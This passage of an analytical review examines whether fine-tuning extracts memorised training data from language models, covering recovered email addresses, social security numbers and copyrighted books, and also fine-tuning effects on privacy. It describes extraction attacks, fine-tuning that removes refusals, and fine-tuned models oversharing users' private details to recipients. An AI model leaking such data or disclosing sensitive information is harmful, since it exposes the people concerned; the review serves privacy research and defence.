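The last row is the best evidence that fine-tuning can recover memorized data. A social security number has nine digits and can't be worked out from a username, so 34 correct answers are far more than luck would produce. The model had learned these numbers but could later produce almost none of them. After fine-tuning on other people's numbers, it could produce some of them again.

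The addresses at other domains are weaker evidence, because a model can sometimes guess a common provider such as Yahoo and add the person's name. Still, the increase from six to 122 is large. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-Neo a name but not the domain, its best result was 1.24% for addresses in its training data and 0.19% for a matching set outside it, so guessing alone achieved very little without the domain. The places in the court cases are also weaker evidence, since a surname can suggest a country.

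Fine-tuning also recovered more than prompting. With 20 pairs, fine-tuning the middle-sized GPT-2 recovered about 70 addresses at other domains and 23 social security numbers, while the best prompts with example pairs recovered about 13 addresses and five numbers. Before the training on WikiText, the two methods performed about equally well, so fine-tuning was better only once there was something to recover. This is hard to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning only teaches a format, because the examples in a prompt can also supply one.

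Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The GPT-2 results support this, with the number of addresses recovered at other domains rising from about 47 in the smallest version to 76 and then 122 in larger ones. The researchers cite the 69.9% for GPT-3.5 as further confirmation, but its recovery rate for addresses at other domains was only about 2%, lower than GPT-2 XL's. The comparison isn't fair, since the researchers had deliberately taught GPT-2 the data, but it gives no reason to think that the trend continues to GPT-3.5.

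It is also uncertain whether GPT-3.5 had learned the Enron emails at all. Chen and colleagues relied on earlier research for evidence that it had. Li and colleagues could not confirm which data OpenAI had used, but they got ChatGPT to reproduce one long Enron email word for word, which suggests that the corpus was in the training data.

The most defensible recovery rate for GPT-3.5 is therefore about 2%, and even some of those answers may be guesses. That rate could still harm people if an attacker had a long list of names. But the fine-tuned model gave an address for every name, so about 98 out of 100 would be wrong, and the attacker would need another way to identify them. The study did not test GPT-3.5 on social security numbers or anything else as sensitive. Its only other test of that model asked where people mentioned in Wikipedia articles lived. Fine-tuning on ten pairs recovered 14.9%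 of those places, compared with 0.8% for jailbreaking, but this information is public and often guessable.

### The New York Times addresses

The New York Times covered the research in December 2023 in *How Strangers Got My Email Address From ChatGPT's Model*. The reporter, Jeremy White, describes an email he had received the previous month from Rui Zhu, a doctoral student at Indiana University Bloomington and one of the Janus researchers. Zhu's team had obtained White's email address from GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with business and personal email addresses for more than 30 of the newspaper's employees.

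The team used the same approach as in the study, fine-tuning the model on a short list of employees' verified names and email addresses. The model then returned others. In the full text, published in the Oman Observer as *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), White reports that 80% of the work addresses were correct. Many of the personal addresses were wrong, some by only a few characters.

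The article presents this as a sign that fine-tuning can make a model recall data from its training. As before, the model may have guessed instead, because employers usually build work addresses from names, and a list of verified addresses would show the model the newspaper's format. Personal addresses are harder to guess, and the model did worse on them. The article doesn't mention a control, such as asking for the addresses of employees who joined the newspaper after the model's training ended. The episode does show that fine-tuning removed the model's refusals, since the fine-tuned model answered requests that ChatGPT would normally have declined.

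OpenAI told the newspaper that safe fine-tuning was very important to it, and that it trains its models to reject requests for private information about people, even when that information is available online. Fine-tuning had just removed this protection. On its website, the company also compared its models to a person who has read a book and put it down, and said that they have no access to their training data afterwards. A model doesn't look up its training files when it answers, but it can reproduce text from them, much as a reader can remember passages from a book. GPT-2 recovered social security numbers this way.

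Prateek Mittal, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the newspaper that he knew of no commercial language model with strong privacy defences, and that companies could not guarantee their models had not learned sensitive information. The Janus researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI had acknowledged the GPT-3.5 results by the time the paper was revised.

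## Whether alignment deletes memorised text or hides it

A chat model that doesn't reproduce its training text may have lost that text during alignment, or the text may still be recoverable from its weights. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated data can help distinguish these cases, because it could make the model produce memorised text that alignment only hid, but should not bring back text that alignment deleted.

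Hiding is easier to prove than deletion. If a model produces a long passage that was absent from the fine-tuning data, its weights must already have contained the passage in some form. Failure to produce it doesn't prove deletion, because another method might still succeed. Alignment could also delete some passages and hide others.

There is little reason to expect alignment training to delete the passages a model memorised earlier, because it doesn't target them. Any deletion would be a side effect, as in catastrophic forgetting.

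### What GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped producing

The main evidence on OpenAI's models comes from Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. In late 2023 and early 2024, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and measured how much of its output was copied. They counted text as copied only if at least 50 tokens in a row (about 38 words) exactly matched existing text. Only 0.02% of the model's output met that standard, compared with between 0.09% and 1.4% for nine open models without alignment.

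GPT-3.5 Turbo might have memorised less than the others. To check, the researchers ran the same test on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model they presumed was similar in size but not aligned. At least 0.85% of its output was copied, about 40 times the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers had to guess the models' sizes and OpenAI had also trained the Instruct model to follow instructions.

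The low rate may also have little to do with refusals. A chatbot replies to a fragment of Wikipedia as if it were a message, while a model without chat training continues the fragment and so has more chances to reproduce memorised text.

Another of the team's experiments gives stronger evidence that the text was still in the model. A repetitive task could make GPT-3.5 Turbo depart from its usual chat behaviour, and with $200 worth of queries the team collected more than 27,000 distinct passages of training text. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so alignment can't have deleted those passages. This method no longer works.

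### Fine-tuning the model to continue text

Nasr and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train the model to continue a text instead of replying to it. They used 1,000 examples, either general documents or passages they had already extracted from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the share of 1,000 answers that contained at least one copied passage.

| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned on general documents | Fine-tuned on extracted passages | Related model without chat alignment |
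|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 11.5% | 20.5% | not tested |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion weights | 0% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 9.6% |

The models fine-tuned on extracted passages were not just repeating those passages. None of the 50-token sequences in GPT-3.5 Turbo's output came from its fine-tuning data, and only 94 of the 195,382 in GPT-4's output did.

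After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo copied training text much more often than the Instruct model did, so the fine-tuning probably did more than undo alignment. Training on passages that the model had memorised may have steered it towards similar text. The 23.7% is good evidence that a lot of memorised text survived alignment, but it doesn't measure how much of it alignment had hidden.

The Llama 2 comparison is cleaner, because Meta released the model both with and without alignment. Alignment reduced the rate from 9.6% to zero, and the more effective kind of fine-tuning restored a little over a third of it. The researchers suggest that the model may contain more memorised text that is harder to extract, but this experiment can't distinguish that from partial deletion.

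### Checking matches against nine terabytes of text

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers built a substitute by combining four large public collections, mostly of web text, into a nine-terabyte corpus. They built a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can use it to find a passage without reading the whole corpus, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

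This method gives a lower bound on copying. It counts a passage as original if GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced it from a book or licensed article that the corpus lacks, or slightly altered the wording. A manual web search for text from 494 outputs found copying in more than 30% of them, while comparison with the corpus found it in only about 15%.

A few matches may have been wrongly counted as memorised, such as alphabetical lists of countries and sequences of dates, which a capable model could write without having memorised them. But the researchers also recovered an exact Bitcoin address and working web links that contained random codes, which guessing can't explain.

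### The personal data they found

Nearly all the personal data in the output came from the repetitive-task prompts. Software that looks for email addresses and phone numbers flagged 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5%. The researchers report recovering personal information about dozens of people.

Fine-tuning exposed much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced four phone numbers or email addresses across three answers, and GPT-4 produced two. Both did so only after training on the extracted passages. The detection software isn't fully reliable, so these counts are approximate.

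The researchers prompted the fine-tuned models with fragments of Wikipedia and did not ask for anyone's details, so any personal data appeared by accident. The low count is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could learn by asking about a particular person. The Janus experiment did test requests about particular people, but its recovery rate for GPT-3.5 was only about 2% once the easily guessed Enron addresses were left out.

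### Recovering whole books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, looked for much longer texts in newer models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn detailed plot summaries into prose, a task a company might reasonably want from a writing assistant. They tested the models on summaries of 81 copyrighted books absent from the fine-tuning data. For 51 of these books, the fine-tuning data contained only work by a different author, Haruki Murakami.

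The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and collected 100 attempts at each one. Their main measure is

coverage = words in the book that fall within a matching run of at least five words ÷ all words in the book

A run of words counts if any attempt produced it, wherever it appears in the book. The researchers removed five-word sequences that also appeared in the prompt, because the model could have copied those from the summary.

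Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4% and never matched more than 26 words in a row. It wrote its own version of each scene rather than refusing the task. After fine-tuning on Murakami, average coverage across the three models was 48.5%, and it exceeded 85% for a few books. The longest match was more than 460 words.

### How much of a book the models really recited

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026), who also worked on the GPT-3.5 study, disputes the high coverage figures. Cooper argues that five words are far too few to show memorisation, for which the usual minimum is about 37 words. A model can easily produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" by chance, especially when it writes about 100 times as much text as the book contains. If the phrase occurs six times in the book, one match counts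 as covering all six.

The summaries make such matches more likely. They are about half as long as the original excerpts and describe events in the same order, so a model that was never trained on the book could still reproduce some of its short phrases.

Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage occurs by chance. Coverage averaged 0.9% between pairs of unrelated books and 11.1% between a book and a fine-tuned model's output for a different book. Both are well below 48.5%, so random overlap can't explain most of the result. But in the second comparison, the model wrote from summaries of the wrong book, so the comparison can't measure how many matches result from knowing the right book's plot and characters. A better control would use books published after the models' training ended, with summaries written in the same way.

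The researchers also found that the similarity between a summary and its excerpt barely predicted the longest match the model produced. This helps show that the long matches didn't come from the prompts, but it doesn't address the objection to the five-word matches.

Those short matches account for most of the coverage. In the tests on authors other than Murakami, runs of five to nine words contained 76.6% of the covered words, and runs of at least 50 words contained only 5.6%. Multiplying that 5.6% by the average coverage suggests the longer runs made up about 2.7% of a typical book. The results for some popular books were very different.

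| Book and model | Coverage | Share of the book in runs of at least 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| Average, 51 books and three models | 48.5% | about 2.7% |

GPT-4o could therefore reproduce most of *Coraline* in long stretches, while the average book yielded only a small amount of text that clearly meets the usual standard. Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised copyrighted text, but disputes how much this experiment found.

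Prompt leakage is an especially poor explanation for some of the long matches. In GPT-4o's output, about 40% of the matching runs longer than 20 words came from a part of the book other than the one summarised in the prompt, so the model could not have assembled them from the summary.

### Training on synthetic stories

Fine-tuning might have taught the models a general skill for guessing an author's words from a summary. To check this, the team trained one set of models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and another on AI-written stories. They then tested both sets on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

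The Woolf models recovered about as much memorised text as the models trained on Murakami. The models trained on synthetic stories had only slightly higher coverage than before fine-tuning and produced almost no long matches. Both the Woolf and synthetic-story models had learned to expand summaries into prose, so that skill alone isn't enough to recover memorised text.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the original training data, and training on them again may revive the model's ability to recite other books it saw during pre-training. This is plausible, but the synthetic stories also differ from published novels in style. A model that learned their style would be less likely to reproduce Atwood's sentences, even if it had memorised them. Training on recent novels the models had never seen would separate the two explanations.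 The team also used only one test book for this comparison.

### The same model before and after alignment

The strongest evidence on deletion comes from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, which Meta released in both pre-trained and aligned forms. The researchers tested both on the same books.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained | up to 92.0% |
| Aligned | 10.5% to 24.5% |
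| Aligned, then fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The pre-trained model reproduced as many as 2,680 words in a row, so it had clearly memorised long passages. Alignment reduced coverage almost to chance level, and training on a different author's books restored most of it. Coverage also recovered for two French novels, although the fine-tuning data were entirely in English. The objection to five-word matches also applies here, but it can't easily explain why coverage of the same books fell and then rose.

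For heavily memorised books, alignment mostly hides the text. It may also delete some, since coverage didn't return to its original level and Llama 2 also recovered only partially. The second round of fine-tuning could also erase some text, which would make alignment look more destructive than it was.

Developers sometimes also add filters outside the weights, which can prevent a leak but leave the memorised text in the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation, which lowered some of its scores. Nasr and colleagues had seen GPT-3.5 Turbo cut off its answers after a few tokens when it began to reproduce New York Times articles named in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

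### From books to private facts

Famous books are unusually easy to memorise because much of their text is repeated in training data, in full copies, extracts and quotations. Among the 81 books, those with more ratings on the website Goodreads had higher coverage (rank correlation 0.70). Nasr and colleagues likewise found that models trained for more epochs on the same data memorised a larger share of it.

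Most private facts appear rarely in training data, so a model is less likely to memorise them. A company's press contact may appear on thousands of web pages, but a private person's phone number may appear on only one. If the model never memorised the number, alignment isn't hiding it, so fine-tuning can't recover it.

Luo and colleagues offer evidence that this is the usual case. They prompted models with the 100 tokens that came just before a phone number in the training text. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed only 0.23% of the numbers correctly. For many of these, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two. Generic requests for lists of email addresses or phone numbers also recovered very little real data. These were pre-trained models without safety alignment, so refusals can't explain the low rates. Larger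 models generally memorise more, so the results may not hold for them.

A fact that appears only once in the training data can still become extractable later. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* describes an experiment that trained GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with email addresses inserted, each exactly once. At regular intervals during training, the researchers prompted the model with 25,000 random web snippets and checked which addresses it produced. The model didn't produce some addresses soon after training on them, but did after training on other text. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses in their experiments.

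Whether an address became extractable depended on what the later training text contained. For each of four addresses, the team repeated the intervening training seven times with different data, and the address became extractable in only about 36% of the runs. For 177 cases of assisted memorisation, they then removed later training text that contained names from the addresses. After retraining, the model produced only 10 of the 177.

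This is the best evidence that training on one person's data can expose another's, even when the second person's address appeared only once. But as with the Enron results, the model may have guessed some of the addresses, because the text the team removed contained the names it would need.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that a model can come close to producing some addresses without doing so. The researchers removed every address they had extracted, trained a new copy of the model on the remaining data, and sent it the same prompts. It produced addresses that the first copy had not. These addresses were already easier for the first copy to predict than the ones that never appeared, so it had probably learned something about them. A privacy test that doesn't find an address therefore can't establish that the model has learned nothing about it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding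 or Removing Personal Information* recommends that privacy audits cover all the data a model has ever trained on, not only the latest batch.

None of this shows that alignment hides large numbers of private facts. As in the Janus team's GPT-2 simulation, the addresses only had to survive a short period of further training, with no alignment afterwards. Researchers could test the question directly by planting random identification numbers in the pre-training data, some once and others many times, and counting how many the model could produce before alignment, after alignment and after fine-tuning. Using random numbers would rule out guessing, and varying the repetition would show how often a private fact must appear before the model memorises it. Until researchers run such a test on a large model, developers can't rely on alignment to erase personal data, and removing the data before pre-training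 is safer.

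## Leaks of the customer's own data, and models that share too much

Customers fine-tune models on patient letters, support tickets and job applications. These contain personal details that may not have been in the original model's training data. The fine-tuned model can memorise some of them, and anyone who can prompt the model might extract them. Cleaning the pre-training data doesn't prevent this, because customers add these records afterwards.

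A fine-tuned model can also expose personal data it never memorised, because an assistant's prompt often includes the user's emails, files or notes from earlier conversations. Contextual privacy means sharing such information only where the norms of the situation allow it, and fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging when sharing is appropriate.

Neither problem involves recovering pre-training data, which is what the Janus team tried to do with the Enron addresses. To prove that a model has leaked a customer's data, researchers must show that it learned a detail during fine-tuning and did not already know it or guess it.

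### Enron emails and GPT-3

The first public test of this on a closed model was *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (Sun, Zemour and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used OpenAI's API to train a GPT-3 model to sort Enron emails into folders, then collected 1,800 pieces of text from it. The output contained 256 items from the emails that the original GPT-3 had not produced in the same number of attempts. Of these, only about 50 were names of people, and more than two thirds were organisations, sums of money or other numbers. About one in 40 of the items the model produced was in the training data.

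In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 149 emails to write the body of an email from its subject line. It reproduced 28% of the personal details in those emails when prompted with their subject lines, and 26% when prompted with subject lines from other emails. An employee using such a tool for an unrelated message could see someone else's details. But they did not test the original GPT-3 on this task, and the Enron emails had been public for years, so some of the details may have come from pre-training.

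### Hospital records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) largely avoided that problem by using private German hospital records. Their largest dataset contained 26,306 discharge summaries, and they trained models to write the follow-up plan for each patient. They masked personal details in the target answers, so the models saw names only in the input. Most of the experiments used LoRA on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights.

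The researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a name in a record and checked whether it continued with that name. In an easier version, they also gave it the name's first letter. An attacker would need that exact passage to do this, for instance from a copy of the record with the names removed. The test may therefore be a poor guide to what people could learn by asking ordinary questions. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Sander and colleagues in which verbatim memorisation did not necessarily predict what people could extract with such questions.

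The original model had not trained on the records, but it completed 25 names correctly when given the first letter. After fine-tuning, the average over five runs was 45.6 correct completions, with 91 in one run and between 29 and 36 in the other four. The number of different names hardly changed, from 15 before fine-tuning to an average of 14 afterwards. These results are weak evidence that fine-tuning exposed additional people.

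Overall, leakage of personal data fell. Without the first-letter hint, the model completed 0.93% of the details correctly before training and 0.60% afterwards. Most of the fall was in postcodes, where correct answers dropped from 775 to 30. Szep and colleagues suggest that the original model was producing plausible postcodes from its general knowledge, and that fine-tuning suppressed this. The fine-tuned model also wrote more placeholders, which it had learned from the masked answers. In two larger models, even the number of correct names fell, from 83 to 48 in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and from 90 to 70 in a Gemma model with 12 billion.

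When the team used more elaborate prompts and counted a match with any name in the dataset, the fine-tuned model produced 49,315 matches. Guessing, rather than a leak, also explains nearly all of these, because the original model produced 49,153.

The results for synthetic financial documents were less reassuring. The total number of details recovered rose from 9,589 to 10,473, although the documents contained many repeated names, such as John Doe.

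### What an attacker needs to know

An attacker who wants one person's details may know little more than that person's name. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested this case with medical and legal questions from Reddit. They assigned the questions to invented people and added exchanges in which the assistant used those people's details, for instance to draft an email to a doctor. Each person appeared in fewer than three conversations on average. Unlike the hospital study, this one put personal data in the answers, which fine-tuning directly trains the model to reproduce.

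The attacker in this study can see the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, and uses them to rank its guesses. The table shows how often the correct answer was among the top 50 guesses for a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights, trained on the medical data.

| Attacker's knowledge | Detail | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
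| Name only | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Name only | Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |
| Name and record with personal details removed | Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Name and record with personal details removed | City | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Name and record with personal details removed | Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% |

These rates are for 50 guesses. With five guesses and only a name, the attacker found the email address 4.6% of the time, up from 2.5% before training.

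Furukawa and Oprea conclude that knowing something about the target makes the attack more successful. For email addresses and cities, though, an attacker who knew only the target's name and the usual subject and format of the records did about as well as one who had the target's own record. The success rates with this limited knowledge were 21.1% for email addresses and 22.3% for cities.

The model's guesses at dates of birth did depend on information about the person, but they were rarely right. When the prompt included background facts such as age, the model's 50 guesses included the correct date 1.5% of the time. Someone who knew a person's exact age could pick 50 of the 365 possible dates at random and succeed about 14% of the time.

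The rise in correct email addresses is more worrying, and it also appeared in a closed model. Given only a person's name, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the correct address 5.5% of the time before the researchers fine-tuned it through its API and 13.2% of the time afterwards. However, the fine-tuned models may have partly learned how the researchers' software composed addresses. Testing them on people invented by the same software but left out of the training data would show how much of the increase came from memorisation.

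Leakage did not rise in every model. After training, the success rate for recovering email addresses with five guesses fell by 0.6 percentage points in a Qwen model with three billion weights, but rose by 4.8 points in the seven-billion-weight model and by 13.8 points in the 14-billion-weight one.

Details that appeared more often in the training data were not consistently easier to recover, though none appeared more than about ten times. In the hospital records also, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it.

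### Why rare details are hard to protect

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, used a comparison that is better at separating memorisation from general learning. They split a dataset in half and trained one model on each half. For a token xₜ in the first half, the target reference advantage is

TRAₜ = log p(xₜ | earlier tokens; first model) − log p(xₜ | earlier tokens; second model)

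Both models can learn what an email address usually looks like, so that knowledge cancels out when the two are compared. Only the first model was trained on a particular person's address. If it gives the next token of that address a probability of 0.8 and the second model gives it 0.1, the advantage is log 8, or about 2.1. A value near zero means that the first model predicts that token about as well as the second does.

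The researchers applied this and three other measures to student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. Models memorised more with smaller datasets, higher learning rates and longer training. Larger models did not consistently memorise more when training stopped at the point where each model did best on examples held back from training. On the essays, the largest model memorised the most when all sizes used the same learning rate, and the least when its rate was lower. Furukawa and Oprea used the same training setup for every model size, so their results may not show the effect of size alone.

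Stopping early removed much of the memorisation, but it protected rare details the least. In one experiment, most examples required information that was in the application. The rest required a random four-digit number that was not in the text, so the model could answer only by memorising it. When these examples made up 1% of the data, the model memorised their numbers far more strongly than when it trained on them alone. Training on the other examples kept improving the overall score, so training ran longer and the model made more passes over the rare ones.

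Similarly, the model can't predict a phone number in a medical letter from the surrounding text, and the overall score mostly reflects the rest of the letter. A developer can therefore follow good practice by stopping training at the best overall score and still deploy a model that has memorised the number.

### What protection costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

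P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. In practice, the software caps the influence of each example on a gradient step and adds random noise. The cap and the noise make it harder for the model to learn the task.

Szep and colleagues compared differential privacy with two methods applied after fine-tuning. Unlearning lowers the probability of selected names, and preference training (DPO) rewards the model for masking personal details. The next table shows the results for the discharge summaries. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans resemble the real ones. The counts are the number of names the model got right when the prompt included the first letter. The small model's figures are averages over several runs, except in the first row, and the large model's figures come from single runs.

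| Training | 1 billion weights: task score | 1 billion weights: names | 8 billion weights: task score | 8 billion weights: names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 25 | 0.399 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 0.739 | 48 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 6) | 0.701 | 27.3 | 0.715 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 0.635 | 51 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 | 0.701 | 3 |

The researchers emphasise that even the best methods reduced direct memorisation by only about 40% in the small model. But the original model got 25 names right without seeing the records, so a method that removed everything fine-tuning had added might leave about 25 correct names. All three methods came close to that number. In the large model, only preference training made a clear difference, and it lowered the task score by about four points.

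Differential privacy reduced performance much more on the other datasets. On the synthetic financial documents, setting ε to 2 reduced the number of recovered names by only 8%, while accuracy fell from 87% to 66%. On a set of about 2,500 pathology reports, setting ε to 6 lowered the task score from 0.86 to 0.55, and the model produced more matches with personal data than after ordinary fine-tuning. The formal guarantee at that setting is also loose, because e⁶ is about 400. It also applies to each record separately, so a name that appears in many records gets less protection.

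In one attempt at protection, Szep and colleagues alternated ordinary training with steps meant to discourage the model from memorising names, but this made the leak far worse. The model produced 6,841 correct names in the discharge-summary test, compared with 91 in the corresponding ordinary run.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a more selective penalty. Their method, TRAP, adds this amount to the loss for each token:

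w · max(0, TRAₜ − ε)

Here w sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a threshold unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The penalty applies only when the first model's advantage over the second exceeds the threshold, so the developer doesn't need to know which tokens are sensitive. In the experiment with random numbers, TRAP reduced memorisation to close to the level of an untrained model, and performance barely dropped. Differential privacy approached that level only when the task loss was several times higher than under ordinary training.

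TRAP offers no formal guarantee, and the team did not test it against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts. It also trains the final model on only half the data, although that model still balanced privacy and performance better than the alternatives trained on all of it.

A customer can also remove personal details before training. Furukawa and Oprea tried this with Presidio, a detection tool from Microsoft. It found every email address but missed roughly 40% of locations, and it mistook medication quantities for dates. General measures of quality fell only slightly after training on the cleaned data. But on tasks that required the medical model to use details the user had supplied, the share it completed without inserting placeholders fell from 100% to 64.3%. Furukawa and Oprea did not report how much personal data an attacker could still recover.

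### A remembered fact in the wrong setting

None of these protections helps when a model misjudges what to share, because the information is already in its prompt. The usual framework for such judgements is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that whether sharing is appropriate depends on the type of information, whom it concerns, who sends and receives it, and the conditions under which it is shared. It is normal for a patient to tell a doctor about a migraine, but usually not for the doctor to tell the patient's employer.

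Assistants that remember earlier conversations often have this problem. An analysis cited in the same paper found health information in the saved memories of 35% of 80 ChatGPT users, and ChatGPT had created 96% of all the entries without being asked. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for the most advanced models on CIMemories, a test in which an assistant with a detailed user profile writes messages to various recipients.

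Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data can make these mistakes more common. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1 has access to the memories of an invented user, Sharon, including her divorce, therapy and suspended professional licence. Sharon asks it to write to her team lead and request a move to another project.

The original model gives changes in Sharon's schedule and professional development as the reasons, which fulfils the request without revealing anything sensitive. A version fine-tuned to be more helpful refers to her reduced hours, her performance in a certification course and her "licensing situation". Sharon asked for the message and the team lead is the right recipient, so no filter for malicious requests would block it. But the message didn't need to mention her licence, and doing so could lead her manager to ask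 why there is a problem with it.

Sharon's details were in the model's prompt both times. The model did not memorise any of them, and fine-tuning changed only what it did with them.

### Helpful and cautious versions of six models

To find out what causes the change, Goel and colleagues generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant and two answers to each. The "helpful" answers drew on other information about the user without asking, while the "control" answers kept to the request or asked for permission. For example, when a user asked about their last appointment, both answers named the doctor and gave the time, but the helpful one also mentioned the user's back pain and offered articles about it.

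The researchers trained separate copies of five OpenAI models and Llama 3 on each set of answers. They tested the copies on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios about sharing sensitive information. In one, a bank manager asks an assistant to send his son some facts about savings for a school project, and the manager's notes contain a customer's account balance. The model has to say whether it may include the balance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

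| Model | Before training | After helpful data | After control data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

Goel and colleagues report an average relative drop of 70.2% for the helpful models and less than 1.5% for the controls. A relative drop is the change divided by the original score, so GPT-4o mini's fall from 84.2% to 1.6% is a drop of 98.1%. The scores in the table give a higher average for the controls, about 7.5%, and three of the six control models fell by 14% to 17%. The helpful models still dropped far more, but the control data harmed some models too.

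The test probably exaggerates how much judgement the helpful models lost. Its questions are yes-or-no, and only withholding the information earns credit, so a model that always answered yes would score zero. Random answers would score about 50%, and four of the helpful models scored much lower. They may have learned to approve almost any use of information while still being able to tell sensitive details from ordinary ones. Adding scenarios in which sharing is appropriate would help to distinguish this from a loss of judgement.

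CIMemories is closer to real use because the model must write a complete message. The helpful models' scores on it fell by 15% on average, a much smaller drop. For GPT-4.1, about three quarters of the violations involved stored details that the task didn't need, most often a home address. The rest disclosed too much medical or legal information to someone who had a legitimate reason to receive some of it. An AI judge scored the messages, and the researchers checked only 30 of them against human ratings.

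### What the control condition shows

Both versions of each model trained on the same requests, and the answers were meant to solve the task equally well. The content of the answers therefore caused most of the collapse, which fine-tuning alone can't explain. What the models learned from office tasks also affected their behavior in very different situations.

However, the comparison doesn't show that helpfulness itself is the cause. Goel and colleagues say the helpful data contain no explicit privacy violations, because a personal assistant may use such information. But they generated the data by asking for answers that crossed contextual boundaries while appearing helpful, so a model trained on thousands of these answers could be expected to cross boundaries elsewhere. Many of the control answers demonstrated asking for permission, so they weren't neutral either.

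Public datasets provide a fairer test of benign fine-tuning. The researchers trained two models for one epoch on 3,000 examples from each of several datasets. The table shows the relative change on PrivacyLens.

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code with added debugging messages | −20.2% | −18.8% |

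Training on school arithmetic had almost no effect, with a change of 1.7%. These drops are much smaller than those from the synthetic data, but they matter more for ordinary customers because companies do train models on support conversations.

The debugging result is the hardest to explain by helpfulness or emotional warmth. The researchers had added code that printed the program's internal variables, and they hypothesize that the models learned to display any available information. They also added irrelevant personal profiles to the empathetic conversations, which increased the drop for GPT-4o mini to 33.3%. Adding financial details as well reduced the drop to 28.5%, so more personal data did not always cause a larger drop.

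Examples in a prompt did not have the same effect as training. Models given up to 256 examples of the helpful behaviour in this way showed no significant loss of privacy, so the change seems to depend on altering the weights.

### Why standard safety tests missed it

Goel and colleagues also gave the models trained on empathetic and customer-support data two standard tests. Scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an AI agent will carry out openly malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%. Scores on a test of common-sense knowledge stayed stable or improved. A developer who relied on these results would conclude that fine-tuning had done no harm.

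AgentHarm measures whether a model refuses malicious requests. In the privacy scenarios, the request is legitimate, and the model should fulfill it without revealing private information. A model can get worse at this and still refuse every malicious task. It can also lose its refusals without getting worse at protecting private information, as in the earlier experiments where fine-tuning on ordinary data removed refusals. A good score on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the other.

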